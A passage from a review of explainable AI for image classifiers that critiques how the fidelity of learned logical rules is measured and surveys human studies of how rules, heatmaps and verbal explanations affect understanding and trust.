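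However, CoReX's scores seem to come from the same images that Aleph learned from, because they correspond to whole numbers of those images, such as 399 of 400 faces and 330 of 331 teapots and vases. A rule that listed every photograph classified as female would score 100% on such a test but explain nothing. A fairer test would use images that Aleph did not learn from.

A surrogate can also agree with a network on most images but fail on the ones that make the network worth using. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studied networks that predict numbers and found surrogates that matched a network closely but had lost its advantage over simpler models. Several predicted the data less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. The same could happen with classifiers. Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 images correctly, including five that simpler models get wrong. A surrogate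 that differs from the network only by misclassifying those five has lost that advantage, but its fidelity is still 95%.

### Twelve arrangements of a face

The rule for VGG16 requires a nose above a mouth and something above the nose. It scored 99.60% without including eyes. This is possible because, if two eyes, a nose and a mouth always fill the same four places, the normal arrangement is the only one of the 12 that fits the rule.

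Rabold's description of the data set supports this assumption. Every picture contains two eyes, one nose and one mouth, placed where the features were in the original photograph. He did not count a face as mixed up if only the left and right eyes were swapped.

At least four different classifiers would sort all 12 arrangements correctly:

- One checks that both eyes, the nose and the mouth are in their normal arrangement.
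- One follows the learned rule.
- One ignores the nose and looks for two eyes at the same height with a mouth well below them.
- One ignores relations and looks for a nose and a mouth at two fixed places in the image.

The learned rule has a fidelity of 100% to all of them. They differ only on pictures that the data set does not contain (1 means "face"):

| Picture | All four parts | Learned rule | Eyes and mouth | Fixed places |
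|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal face | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any of the 11 mixed-up faces | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One eye painted over | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nose painted over | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole face moved sideways | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rabold and colleagues made the data set by painting over features by hand, so they could also have produced faces with one eye or no nose. Without such pictures, nobody can tell whether VGG16's classifications depend on the eyes.

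Every picture in the data set contains the same parts, so the networks' accuracy shows that they respond to where the parts are. This conclusion does not depend on the learned rules.

### Do the rules only mimic the network?

The four classifiers illustrate BIFOLD's objection that rules fitted to a network's outputs only mimic its decisions. Rabold himself says that the surrogate mimics the network and that every simplification discards part of what the network does.

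One reply is that many users mainly need to know how the classifier will behave. A quality inspector, for example, wants to know which wheel rims it will reject. If a rule predicted this correctly for every rim the factory could produce, the inspector could rely on the rule even if the network reached its answers differently.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) defines a completely faithful explanation as one from which a surrogate can reproduce the network's output for every possible input. In the terms used here, that is perfect fidelity on all images, including faces with one eye. Matching a network on 1,998 pictures generated by the same procedure is a much weaker result.

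The objection that a rule only mimics the classifier is therefore serious until the rule has passed tests on new kinds of pictures, which weaken the objection. Methods that look inside the network don't automatically avoid this problem, since one version of Symbolic XAI, Schnake and colleagues' method, also works from the network's outputs for altered inputs.

Two programs can give the same output for every image but compute it differently, so tests on images can't distinguish them. For example, one tower classifier might compare each pair of disks while another works through the stack recursively. If a rule passes such tests, that supports the claim that the network behaves as if it followed the rule, but showing that it does follow the rule requires evidence from inside the network.

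### Pictures that put a rule at risk

A useful test picture is one on which the rule and a plausible rival give different answers. Which pictures these are depends on what the rule states. For rules that use relations, negation, quantification or recursion, suitable pairs would be:

| Rule | Should change the output | Should not change it |
|---|---|---|
| Green is left of blue | Swap the two blocks | Move both blocks but keep their order |
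| There is no weapon | Add a weapon | Add an umbrella of the same size |
| Every blowhole is smaller than 0.5 mm | Enlarge one from 0.2 to 0.6 mm | Enlarge one from 0.2 to 0.4 mm |
| Each disk is smaller than the one below | Add a disk that is too large to a tall tower | Add a smaller disk to a tall tower |

For the last rule, the towers should be taller than any in the training data.

The two kinds of change need separate scores. Suppose a researcher makes 100 pictures of each kind for the rule about green and blue. A classifier that ignores the order of the blocks will keep its answer on all 200, and one that rejects any altered picture will change its answer on all 200. In both cases the rule predicts half of the answers correctly, so a single average would not distinguish these two failures.

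Kumar and Ahuja object to tests that delete concepts because it is unclear how to delete one concept completely without affecting others, and because the result may be so unlike a normal image that the network's response means little. Swapping and inserting can also produce unnatural images, so the right-hand column of the table lists similar edits as controls.

### Switching off the concepts in a rule

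When rules refer to filters in the network, researchers can intervene on the network instead of the image. Finzel and colleagues did this with CoReX by masking selected filters, which means setting their outputs to zero. They first masked the filters that CoReX had discarded as irrelevant, then also masked those that appeared in the learned rules.

They measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the network's "face" answers that are correct, and recall, the share of faces that it recognises:

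F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The results include these:

| Images | Irrelevant filters masked | F1 | Total with rule filters | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso, training | 164 | 0.9921 | 208 | 0.2985 |
| Picasso, test | 162 | 0.9924 | 193 | 0.6689 |
| "Female", training | 8 | 0.9913 | 18 | 0.9437 |
| Teapots | 14 | 1.0000 | 24 | 1.0000 |

On the Picasso training pictures, masking 164 irrelevant filters barely harmed the classifier, but masking the 44 filters in the rules cut its score to 0.2985. A network would get that score if, for example, it recognised only about 18% of the faces and raised no false alarms. On the test pictures the score was 0.6689, about the same as the 0.667 a network would get by calling every picture a face. The filters in the rules therefore matter to the network, at least as a group, and the 304 other relevant filters in the training experiment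 could not make up for losing them.

For teapots, the rules had a fidelity of 99.7%, but masking the ten filters in them did not change the network's F1. The network can therefore classify teapots without the concepts that the rules name. It may have hardly used these filters, or it may have used them but had others that could do the same job. Masking may also have lowered the network's output scores by too little to change any answer, which F1 would not show because it counts only right and wrong answers.

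The experiment lacks an important control. To test whether the concepts in the rules are especially important, the researchers would have to mask 44 other relevant filters, chosen at random, and repeat this many times. If F1 usually fell to about 0.3 in those runs too, the filters in the rules would be no more important than the others. The random filters should also be about as relevant as those in the rules. Finzel and colleagues found that the concepts in the broadest rules usually ranked near the top for relevance, so the drop in F1 may only confirm that relevance propagation had ranked the filters well.

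Even with this control, masking would not test whether the classifier uses relations. Suppose one network requires a spout to the right of a handle, and another only requires a spout and a handle. Switching off the spout filter affects both in the same way, because it removes the spout wherever it is. The masking results therefore cannot support Finzel and colleagues' conclusion that the arrangement of concepts also contributes to the classifier's performance.

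A test of the relation has to keep both concepts in the image and change their arrangement. Mirroring a photograph of a teapot does this by moving the spout from the right of the handle to the left, and the result still looks like a natural photograph. If the network still classifies it as a teapot, the spout did not need to be on the right for that classification.

### Controls with random concepts

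A measure of how well an explanation matches a network should give worse scores to worse explanations. Kumar and Ahuja tested this by starting with a perfect explanation and gradually replacing it with random numbers. They used the last layer of a network that sorts photographs into about 100 classes. If a class has one concept, the layer calculates its score as

score = α · (h · v)

where h is the list of the image's features, v is a direction that represents the concept, and α is the concept's importance. An explanation that uses the network's own values for v and α reproduces its scores exactly, apart from a constant for each class.

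When the researchers replaced the importances with random numbers, the explanation still predicted the network's top class for 97.5% of the images. The figure fell to 1.3% when they also randomised the directions. An explanation can therefore have high fidelity even if it is badly wrong about how much each concept matters.

Their own measure, SURF, compares the probabilities for all classes:

error = ½ · Σ |p − p̂|

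Here p is the network's probability for a class and p̂ is the explanation's. For example, if the network gives three classes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the explanation gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the first class is the most probable in both, but the error is ½ · (0 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. With random importances, the average error was 0.862, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. An earlier measure gave random importances a perfect score because it did not use the importances in its calculation. One version of another measure rated completely random explanations above perfect ones.

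Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover concepts automatically. One predicted the network's top class for 99.7% of the images but had an error of 0.384. The lowest error was 0.195, and they concluded that none of the methods was faithful. SURF assumes that an explanation is a weighted sum of concepts in the last layer, so it does not apply directly to first-order rules. A poor score may partly reflect this assumption.

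A random control can also be applied to rules. A researcher could give each image the facts of another image chosen at random, then have Aleph learn new rules. Any agreement between these rules and the network would be due to chance. If they agreed with the network nearly as often as the original rules did, the original fidelity would be little evidence that those rules match the network. This is a real possibility for CoReX, because Aleph has many filters to choose from.

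Another useful control keeps the concepts and removes the relations. If "spout and handle" matches the network's output as often as "spout right of handle", the relation adds nothing to the rule's fidelity. For the Picasso faces, removing every relation would reduce fidelity to about 50%.

### Do the same rules come back?

If a rule describes how a network treats a class, the learning program should produce a similar rule from different images of that class. CoReX's results allow a partial check, because Finzel and colleagues learned separate rules from training and test images for the same network and published the three broadest rules from each run.

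For Picasso faces, the two runs share none of these rules, and only two of the nine filters in the rules appear in both runs. For "female", the concepts were fairly stable, with four of five filters appearing in both runs, but the relations were not, since no pair of filters appears in both. For example, concept 259 is above concept 439 in the training rules but above concept 496 in the test rules.

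For "male", both runs produced the same broadest rule, "concept 259 is above concept 417". However, another of the three test rules is "concept 259 is below concept 417". Together, the two rules require little more than the presence of both concepts, unless the rules differ in whether the concepts count for or against the class. The published sentences don't include that information.

The explanation also depends on the learning program and its settings. On the Picasso training pictures, Aleph's rules used 44 concepts and had a fidelity of 98.6%. Popper, limited to 30 minutes, produced rules with 3 concepts in one setting and 193 in another, with almost the same fidelity (87.5% and 86.6%). A user's impression of how complicated the network's decision was would therefore depend heavily on which explanation they saw.

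A rule that disappears when the images change is poor evidence for the reason behind a decision, but it is not necessarily false. If eyes and hair usually appear together, a rule about either may predict the network's answers. It would help to report how often each rule returns over many random selections of images.

### Testing the concepts themselves

Rules also inherit errors from the concepts they use. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) audits concepts in images of the retina by altering superpixels and recording how the confidence in each concept shifts. It then trains a surrogate made of decision trees to predict these shifts. The surrogate generally predicted them better for concepts outlined by a segmentation model than for concepts from a vision-language model, where the results varied more. This suggests that a concept tied to a visible region is easier to check than one that exists only as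 a phrase. However, this fidelity test only covers how concepts respond to changes in the image, and a concept can respond predictably without affecting the classifier's decision.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) analyses models that insert a layer of named concepts between a trained network's features and its answer. Programs often supply the concept labels, and some of these are wrong. The paper shows that training with such labels still leads to the right concepts if the errors are not systematically correlated with the features the network has learned. If a program tends to label women with lipstick as smiling, and the network has learned to recognise lipstick, the errors violate this condition. The concept named "smiling" will then partly respond to lipstick, and checking it against more labels from the same program will not reveal the mistake.

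## Testing whether people understand and use the explanations

An explanation can match a classifier perfectly and still not help the person who reads it. Experiments with human participants can measure at least four outcomes:

- Preference: which explanation people like best or consider most helpful.
- Understanding: whether people can predict what the classifier will do with a new image, for example after two blocks have changed places.
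- Better decisions: whether people make fewer mistakes in their own work, such as diagnosis.
- Warranted trust: whether people accept the classifier's answers when they are right and reject them when they are wrong.

An explanation can improve one of these and worsen another. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether each of 100 X-rays shows a disease, and a classifier gives the right answer for 80 of them:

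| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Doctor's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 82 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |

With explanations, the doctor accepts 92 of the classifier's answers instead of 78 but makes two more mistakes. A questionnaire that measured only the doctor's trust in the classifier would make the explanations look successful.

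### A rule that people could apply but not find

Muggleton and colleagues tested people's understanding directly to find out whether a learning program could meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires people to do better with the learned rule than with the training data alone. They used a definition that Schmid and others proposed in 2017, by which a rule is comprehensible to the extent that people can classify new cases correctly after studying it briefly.

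The participants were 43 students of cognitive science who knew Prolog but had no background in ILP. The researchers disguised the family relation "grandparent" as a relation called "exothermic" in an invented branch of chemistry, so that nobody could rely on their knowledge of families. One group of 22 students first saw only the facts and the positive and negative examples. They tried to describe the rule and answered seven questions about new cases. They then saw the rules that Metagol had learned and answered seven similar questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task instead of this first part, then saw the rules.

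| Group | What they had seen | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples first | Examples only | 1.76 |
| Examples first | Examples, then learned rules | 5.24 |
| Rules only | Learned rules | 4.33 |

Thirteen of the 22 students attempted a description, and only one got the rule right. The researchers left this student out of the scores.

Practice cannot explain most of the improvement, because the second group did almost as well without having seen the first test (4.33 against 5.24, a difference that was not statistically significant). But some of the gain may come from a greater willingness to answer. Five of the seven questions asked only whether a relation held, so a student who guessed would get about 2.5 of those right. A mean of 1.76 suggests that many students left questions unanswered or admitted that they did not know.

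The experiment is still the best evidence that people can learn something from a relational rule that they would not have discovered on their own. However, it involved no images and no neural network, and the rules were correct. No group received a different kind of explanation, so the experiment does not show how rules compare with highlighting.

### Names, helper concepts and recursion

An earlier experiment in the same paper examined what makes a rule hard to read. It had 78 participants, again students with some knowledge of Prolog, who worked through four family relations under the meaningless name p. In some versions, the rules used an invented predicate, a helper concept that a learning program defines for itself. Here the helper, p1, meant "parent". With it, and with descriptive variable names in place of the single letters that the students saw, the rules for "ancestor" were:

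```
p(Older, Younger) :- p1(Older, Younger).
p(Older, Younger) :- p1(Older, Child), p(Child, Younger).
p1(Parent, Child) :- father(Parent, Child).
p1(Parent, Child) :- mother(Parent, Child).
```

The students answered seven questions about each relation and tried to give it a proper name. The mean scores below are weighted averages of the published results for students who named the relation correctly, incorrectly or not at all:

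| Relation | Rules without helper | Rules with helper | Mean score out of 7 | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 5.7 | 28 of 78 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 5.9 | 50 of 78 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 6.2 | 54 of 78 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 32 of 78 |

Students found "ancestor" much harder than "great-grandparent" without the helper, even though "ancestor" has half as many rules. The likely reason is recursion, because the reader has to apply the second rule repeatedly and keep track of each step. Many wrong names for "ancestor" were too general, such as "related". These students had noticed that the rule connects family members but missed that it follows a line of descent.

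All students saw "ancestor" last, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not control for fatigue. But scores had risen across the first three relations, so fatigue would have had to set in rather suddenly. Training seems to help a great deal. In a pilot study, 13 of 16 computer science students with a strong background in Prolog answered every question correctly.

This is a disadvantage of the recursive explanations that Schmid uses the Tower of Hanoi example to recommend. Recursion shortens the rule, but may make it take longer to understand. The English sentence about the tower avoids this problem by using "each", so readers can understand that each disk is smaller than the one below without tracing a proof.

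The helper predicate did not make rules easier in general. It came closest to helping with "great-grandparent", where it reduces eight rules to three, when the other predicates also had meaningless names and the students answered the questions before naming the relation. That effect was not quite significant (p = 0.09, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 9% of such experiments).

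Familiar names helped more reliably. The students understood rules with "father" and "mother" better than rules with q1 and q2, and those who found the right name for a relation answered more questions correctly. For "ancestor", students who found the name scored 5.75 and those who chose a wrong one scored 3.08. Finding the name may have helped them answer, or understanding the rule may have helped them do both. Asking students to think of a name before the questions did not help, which favours the second possibility. A rule such as "concept 27 is above concept 311" is therefore likely to be hard to use until someone has named its concepts, even if it describes the classifier accurately.

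### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that a correct explanation can lower people's performance. They taught people to win the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible wins correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, though few players would notice this.

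A learning program had found rules for positions that the first player can win in one, two or three moves. The rules rely on the idea of a pair, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty:

- **One move:** make a move that wins.
- **Two moves:** make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- **Three moves:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair, such that your opponent's reply leaves you with no pair but in a position that you can win in two moves.

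The main comparison involved 58 people from an online platform, all with average scores on a first test. Everyone practised on nine positions and learned which move was right. Half also received the explanations, in words and pictures, including why the wrong move failed. On the second test, the explanations made no difference to one-move wins. The people who had received them did better on two-move wins (p = 0.028), but their performance on three-move wins fell after the explanations (p = 0.005).

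The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Since the researchers tested three kinds of position, a common correction for multiple tests would lower the threshold for significance from 5% to about 1.7%, and only the harmful effect would remain significant. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent benefit or harm. The researchers attributed this partly to adults already knowing the game and school pupils receiving too much information.

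Ai and colleagues explain the results with a "cognitive window". An explanation has to be simple enough to learn, and it has to make the task easier than solving it from scratch. They measure the first condition by the number of programs that a learner might have to search through:

B = mⁿ · p^((1+j)n)

Here m is the number of rule templates, p the number of predicates, j the largest number of conditions in a rule and n the number of rules. With four templates, two predicates and at most two conditions, this gives 32ⁿ programs, which is 1,024 for two rules, about a million for four and about 34 billion for seven. The three-move strategy has seven rules when written out in full. For the second condition, they estimate the effort of applying a strategy by counting the symbols a program would process. The one-move rule offers no shortcut, but counting pairs saves a player from imagining every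 reply.

The limits of the window came from the participants' own descriptions of their moves. Few online participants could describe more than about two rules' worth of the three-move strategy, and few students more than four. Because these limits come from the same experiments they are supposed to explain, their agreement with the results is a weak test. The written descriptions also improved less than the paper suggests. For two-move wins, 2 of 37 descriptions from online participants who received explanations were of high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from those who did not.

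Long explanations of image classifiers could have the same problem. For example, nobody could keep in mind all 44 filters in CoReX's rules for Picasso faces.

Finzel, however, concludes from psychological research that explanations with more information help people understand better, because people recognise things more easily than they recall them. She adds that experts probably need less detail than novices. Her conclusion may be consistent with the cognitive window, since players of the Island Game had to remember the strategy for a later test, while an explanation of an image can stay on the screen next to it. A long explanation may therefore do less harm if the reader can consult it at any time.

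### The mental cost of "not"

Negation lets a sentence state that a weapon is missing, but it slows readers down. In a 1972 experiment, Herbert Clark and William Chase asked people whether sentences such as "The star is above the plus" matched a picture. Adding "not" slowed their answers by more than half a second, on a task that otherwise took about two seconds.

The delay also depended on whether the sentence was true. People judged affirmative sentences faster when they were true, but sentences with "not" faster when they were false, and true sentences with "not" took longest of all. An explanation that mentions an absence normally needs this slowest kind of sentence, because a statement such as "the person is not holding a weapon" is meant to be true of the photograph.

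One reason may be that people first think of what the sentence denies. In 2007, Barbara Kaup and colleagues had people read sentences such as "There was no eagle in the sky" and then identify a picture of an eagle. They were faster when the eagle's wings were spread, as they would be in the sky, than when they were folded. Someone who reads "no weapon" may likewise think of a weapon first.

Negations are easier to understand when the reader had a reason to expect the missing thing. Peter Wason showed this in 1965 with sets of eight circles, seven of one colour and one of another. People completed negative statements about a circle's colour more easily when the circle was the odd one out. This fits Miller's point about contrast classes. "Not holding a weapon" should be easy to understand if the question is why the classifier labelled the image "peaceful" rather than "threatening", and confusing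 if nobody had thought of weapons.

The order of the rules can also hide negation, as in Vasu and colleagues' list for classifying rooms. Readers may not realise that its rule for living rooms applies only when the rule for dining rooms above it does not. Muggleton and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Stephen Bach and Jure Leskovec that compared such lists with sets of independent rules. People asked to describe a class were three times more accurate with the sets, took less time and gave shorter descriptions.

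Muggleton and colleagues also cite a study by Brian Lim and others (2009), which compared explanations of why a system did something with explanations of why it did not do something else. People understood less with the second kind, though they still performed adequately. None of these experiments used explanations of image classifiers, but their results suggest using "not" when the absence answers the user's question, and otherwise a positive wording, such as "the hands are empty" instead of "the person is not holding anything".

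### What people say helps them

Rabold and colleagues asked 73 people which kinds of explanation they found helpful. The participants saw two subjects, the relation "grandfather" in a family tree and Winston's arches in drawings. For the family tree, they imagined explaining the relation to a friend from a culture with different family terms. For the arches, they imagined teaching a five-year-old to build one. The four kinds of explanation were:

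- **Rule:** a description of an arch as a triangular block resting on two rectangular ones, with a gap between the two.
- **Example:** a structure that is an arch.
- **Near miss:** the same structure, except that the two supporting blocks touch.
- **Far miss:** a structure that differs from the arch in more ways.

Participants first chose between two kinds at a time, in every possible combination. The paper reports each kind's share of all choices. Since each kind appeared in only half of the comparisons, its share could not exceed 50%, and doubling the share gives the proportion of its comparisons that it won:

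| | Grandfather | Arch |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 86% | 60% |
| Example | 74% | 90% |
| Near miss | 34% | 36% |
| Far miss | 6% | 16% |

People preferred the sentence for the abstract relation and the picture for the arch. This fits poorly with the view that words explain relations in images better than pictures do, because an arch is defined by relations such as supporting and not touching.

Participants also rated how well each kind served three purposes, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (absolutely):

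| Subject and purpose | Rule | Example | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather: the general concept | 4.97 | 4.52 | 2.93 | 2.19 |
| Grandfather: why an example belongs | 4.14 | 4.70 | 2.49 | 2.37 |
| Grandfather: what does not belong | 2.95 | 2.62 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| Arch: the general concept | 4.45 | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.36 |
| Arch: why an example belongs | 4.56 | 4.27 | 2.74 | 2.38 |
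| Arch: what does not belong | 3.25 | 2.73 | 3.95 | 3.82 |

People rated the rule higher than the example for understanding why a particular structure was an arch. This purpose is the closest to explaining a single classification, so the ratings support verbal explanations more than the overall preferences do.

Near misses scored highest for showing what does not belong to the concept. Only near and far misses show something outside the concept, so comparing these two is fairer than comparing near misses with the other kinds of explanation. Near misses scored clearly higher than far misses for "grandfather" (4.30 against 3.67) but only slightly higher for the arch (3.95 against 3.82). Rabold and colleagues suggest that the arches may be so simple that almost any counterexample works.

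In a second round, participants compared pairs of explanations. In his dissertation, Rabold takes the results as a sign that combining a verbal explanation with a visual example helps people, and he cites research on learning from words and pictures. For "grandfather", the rule with an example was the clear favourite. For the arch, however, participants chose two pictures, an example and a near miss, about as often (27% of choices) as the rule with an example (25%).

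These results show which explanations people preferred. Participants did not have to recognise a new arch, so the study cannot show that the preferred explanations taught them more. They also did not have to understand an image classifier.

### Four bird experts

The study of CoReX by Finzel and colleagues did use explanations of a trained network. The network distinguished two groups of sparrows (Brewer's and vesper sparrows from song and fox sparrows) and two groups of blackbirds (Brewer's and rusty blackbirds from red-winged and tricolored ones). Four people with experience in birdwatching, species identification or bird photography ranked four kinds of explanation:

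- a heatmap
- a verbal explanation, which a template had produced from a Prolog rule
- CoReX's combination of the two
- an official description of the species

The raters gave four points to the most useful explanation and one point to the least useful. They practised beforehand and then worked independently. The combined explanations and the official descriptions both scored higher than heatmaps or sentences alone.

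The researchers measured agreement between the raters with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For sparrows, alpha was 0.70, so the raters disagreed about 30% as much as they would have by chance. For blackbirds, it was only 0.18, so they disagreed about 82% as much as they would have by chance. The overall alpha was 0.44. Finzel and colleagues write that these values indicate that the ratings did not result from chance. That conclusion is reasonable for sparrows, but the agreement on blackbirds is too low to support a common ranking.

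Four people are also too few to support conclusions about bird experts in general. If experts had no overall preference between combined explanations and heatmaps, so that each rater's preference was like a coin toss, all four would still favour the combined version in one study out of 16, or about 6% of the time. Even complete agreement would therefore miss the usual 5% threshold. More pictures would make each rater's preference clearer, but generalising to other experts would still require more raters.

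The raters ranked the explanations by how useful they were for telling the birds apart. The official descriptions scored highly, although they contain no information about the network and so cannot explain its decisions. An explanation that matched them could therefore have scored highly even if the network had relied on something else in the image, such as the branch under the bird. The raters also did not have to spot the network's mistakes, so the study offers little support for the paper's claim that combined explanations help people assess how well a network classifies.

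A study of this size can show whether experts understand the explanations and which wordings confuse them. It can also justify a larger experiment in which people predict the network's answers or find its errors.

### When a sentence is too convincing

The closest test of how verbal explanations affect decisions about images is a 2021 experiment by Anna Thaler and Ute Schmid. Participants classified aerial views of invented ancient grave sites with the help of a computer system. Some received verbal explanations of the system's decisions, and others received information about its errors. The explanations improved the joint performance of person and system on new cases and people's understanding of what distinguished the graves. They also made people more confident and increased their trust in the system.

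This is encouraging because understanding and decisions improved together with trust. But the experiment compared verbal explanations with no explanations, so it does not show that words work better than highlighting. And more trust is an improvement only if people can still tell when the system is wrong.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Maxime Kayser and colleagues had 85 healthcare practitioners examine chest X-rays with advice from an AI system. The practitioners saw heatmaps, free-text explanations or both, and the researchers varied whether the advice and the explanations were correct. When practitioners saw only text, they relied significantly too much on the AI and accepted wrong advice too often. Adding a heatmap reduced this over-reliance. How useful each kind of explanation was also depended on how much correct information it contained and on whether correct explanations went with correct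 advice.

The sentences in this study were not translations of logical rules, so the result does not transfer directly to CoReX or LIME-Aleph. There is still reason to expect a similar effect, because a sentence sounds equally certain whether the rule behind it has a fidelity of 99% or 60%, and readers can't tell from it whether someone chose the wrong name for a concept. Readers may also tolerate errors in fluent text, as Wojciechowski and colleagues' annotators did.

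A heatmap may help readers check a verbal explanation. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the heatmap highlights the right shoulder, a doctor has a reason to doubt the answer. This is a reason to combine the two regardless of which explanations people prefer. The check only works if the heatmap and the text both come from the same classifier's calculations. If a separate program marked whatever the text mentioned, the two would agree even when both were wrong.

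Highlighting can mislead people as well. In another 2024 study of chest X-rays, Drew Prinster and colleagues explained AI advice to physicians either by marking regions of the image or by showing similar images from earlier cases. Physicians accepted the advice more quickly when they saw marked regions, whether the advice was right or wrong. But highlighting also led Ribeiro and colleagues' students to trust the bad wolf classifier less, because it showed them that the classifier relied on snow. A sentence such as "this is a wolf because there is snow" would probably have the same effect. A plausible sentence about a bad classifier, such as "this is a wolf because its ears are above its eyes", is a harder case because it gives the reader no reason for suspicion.
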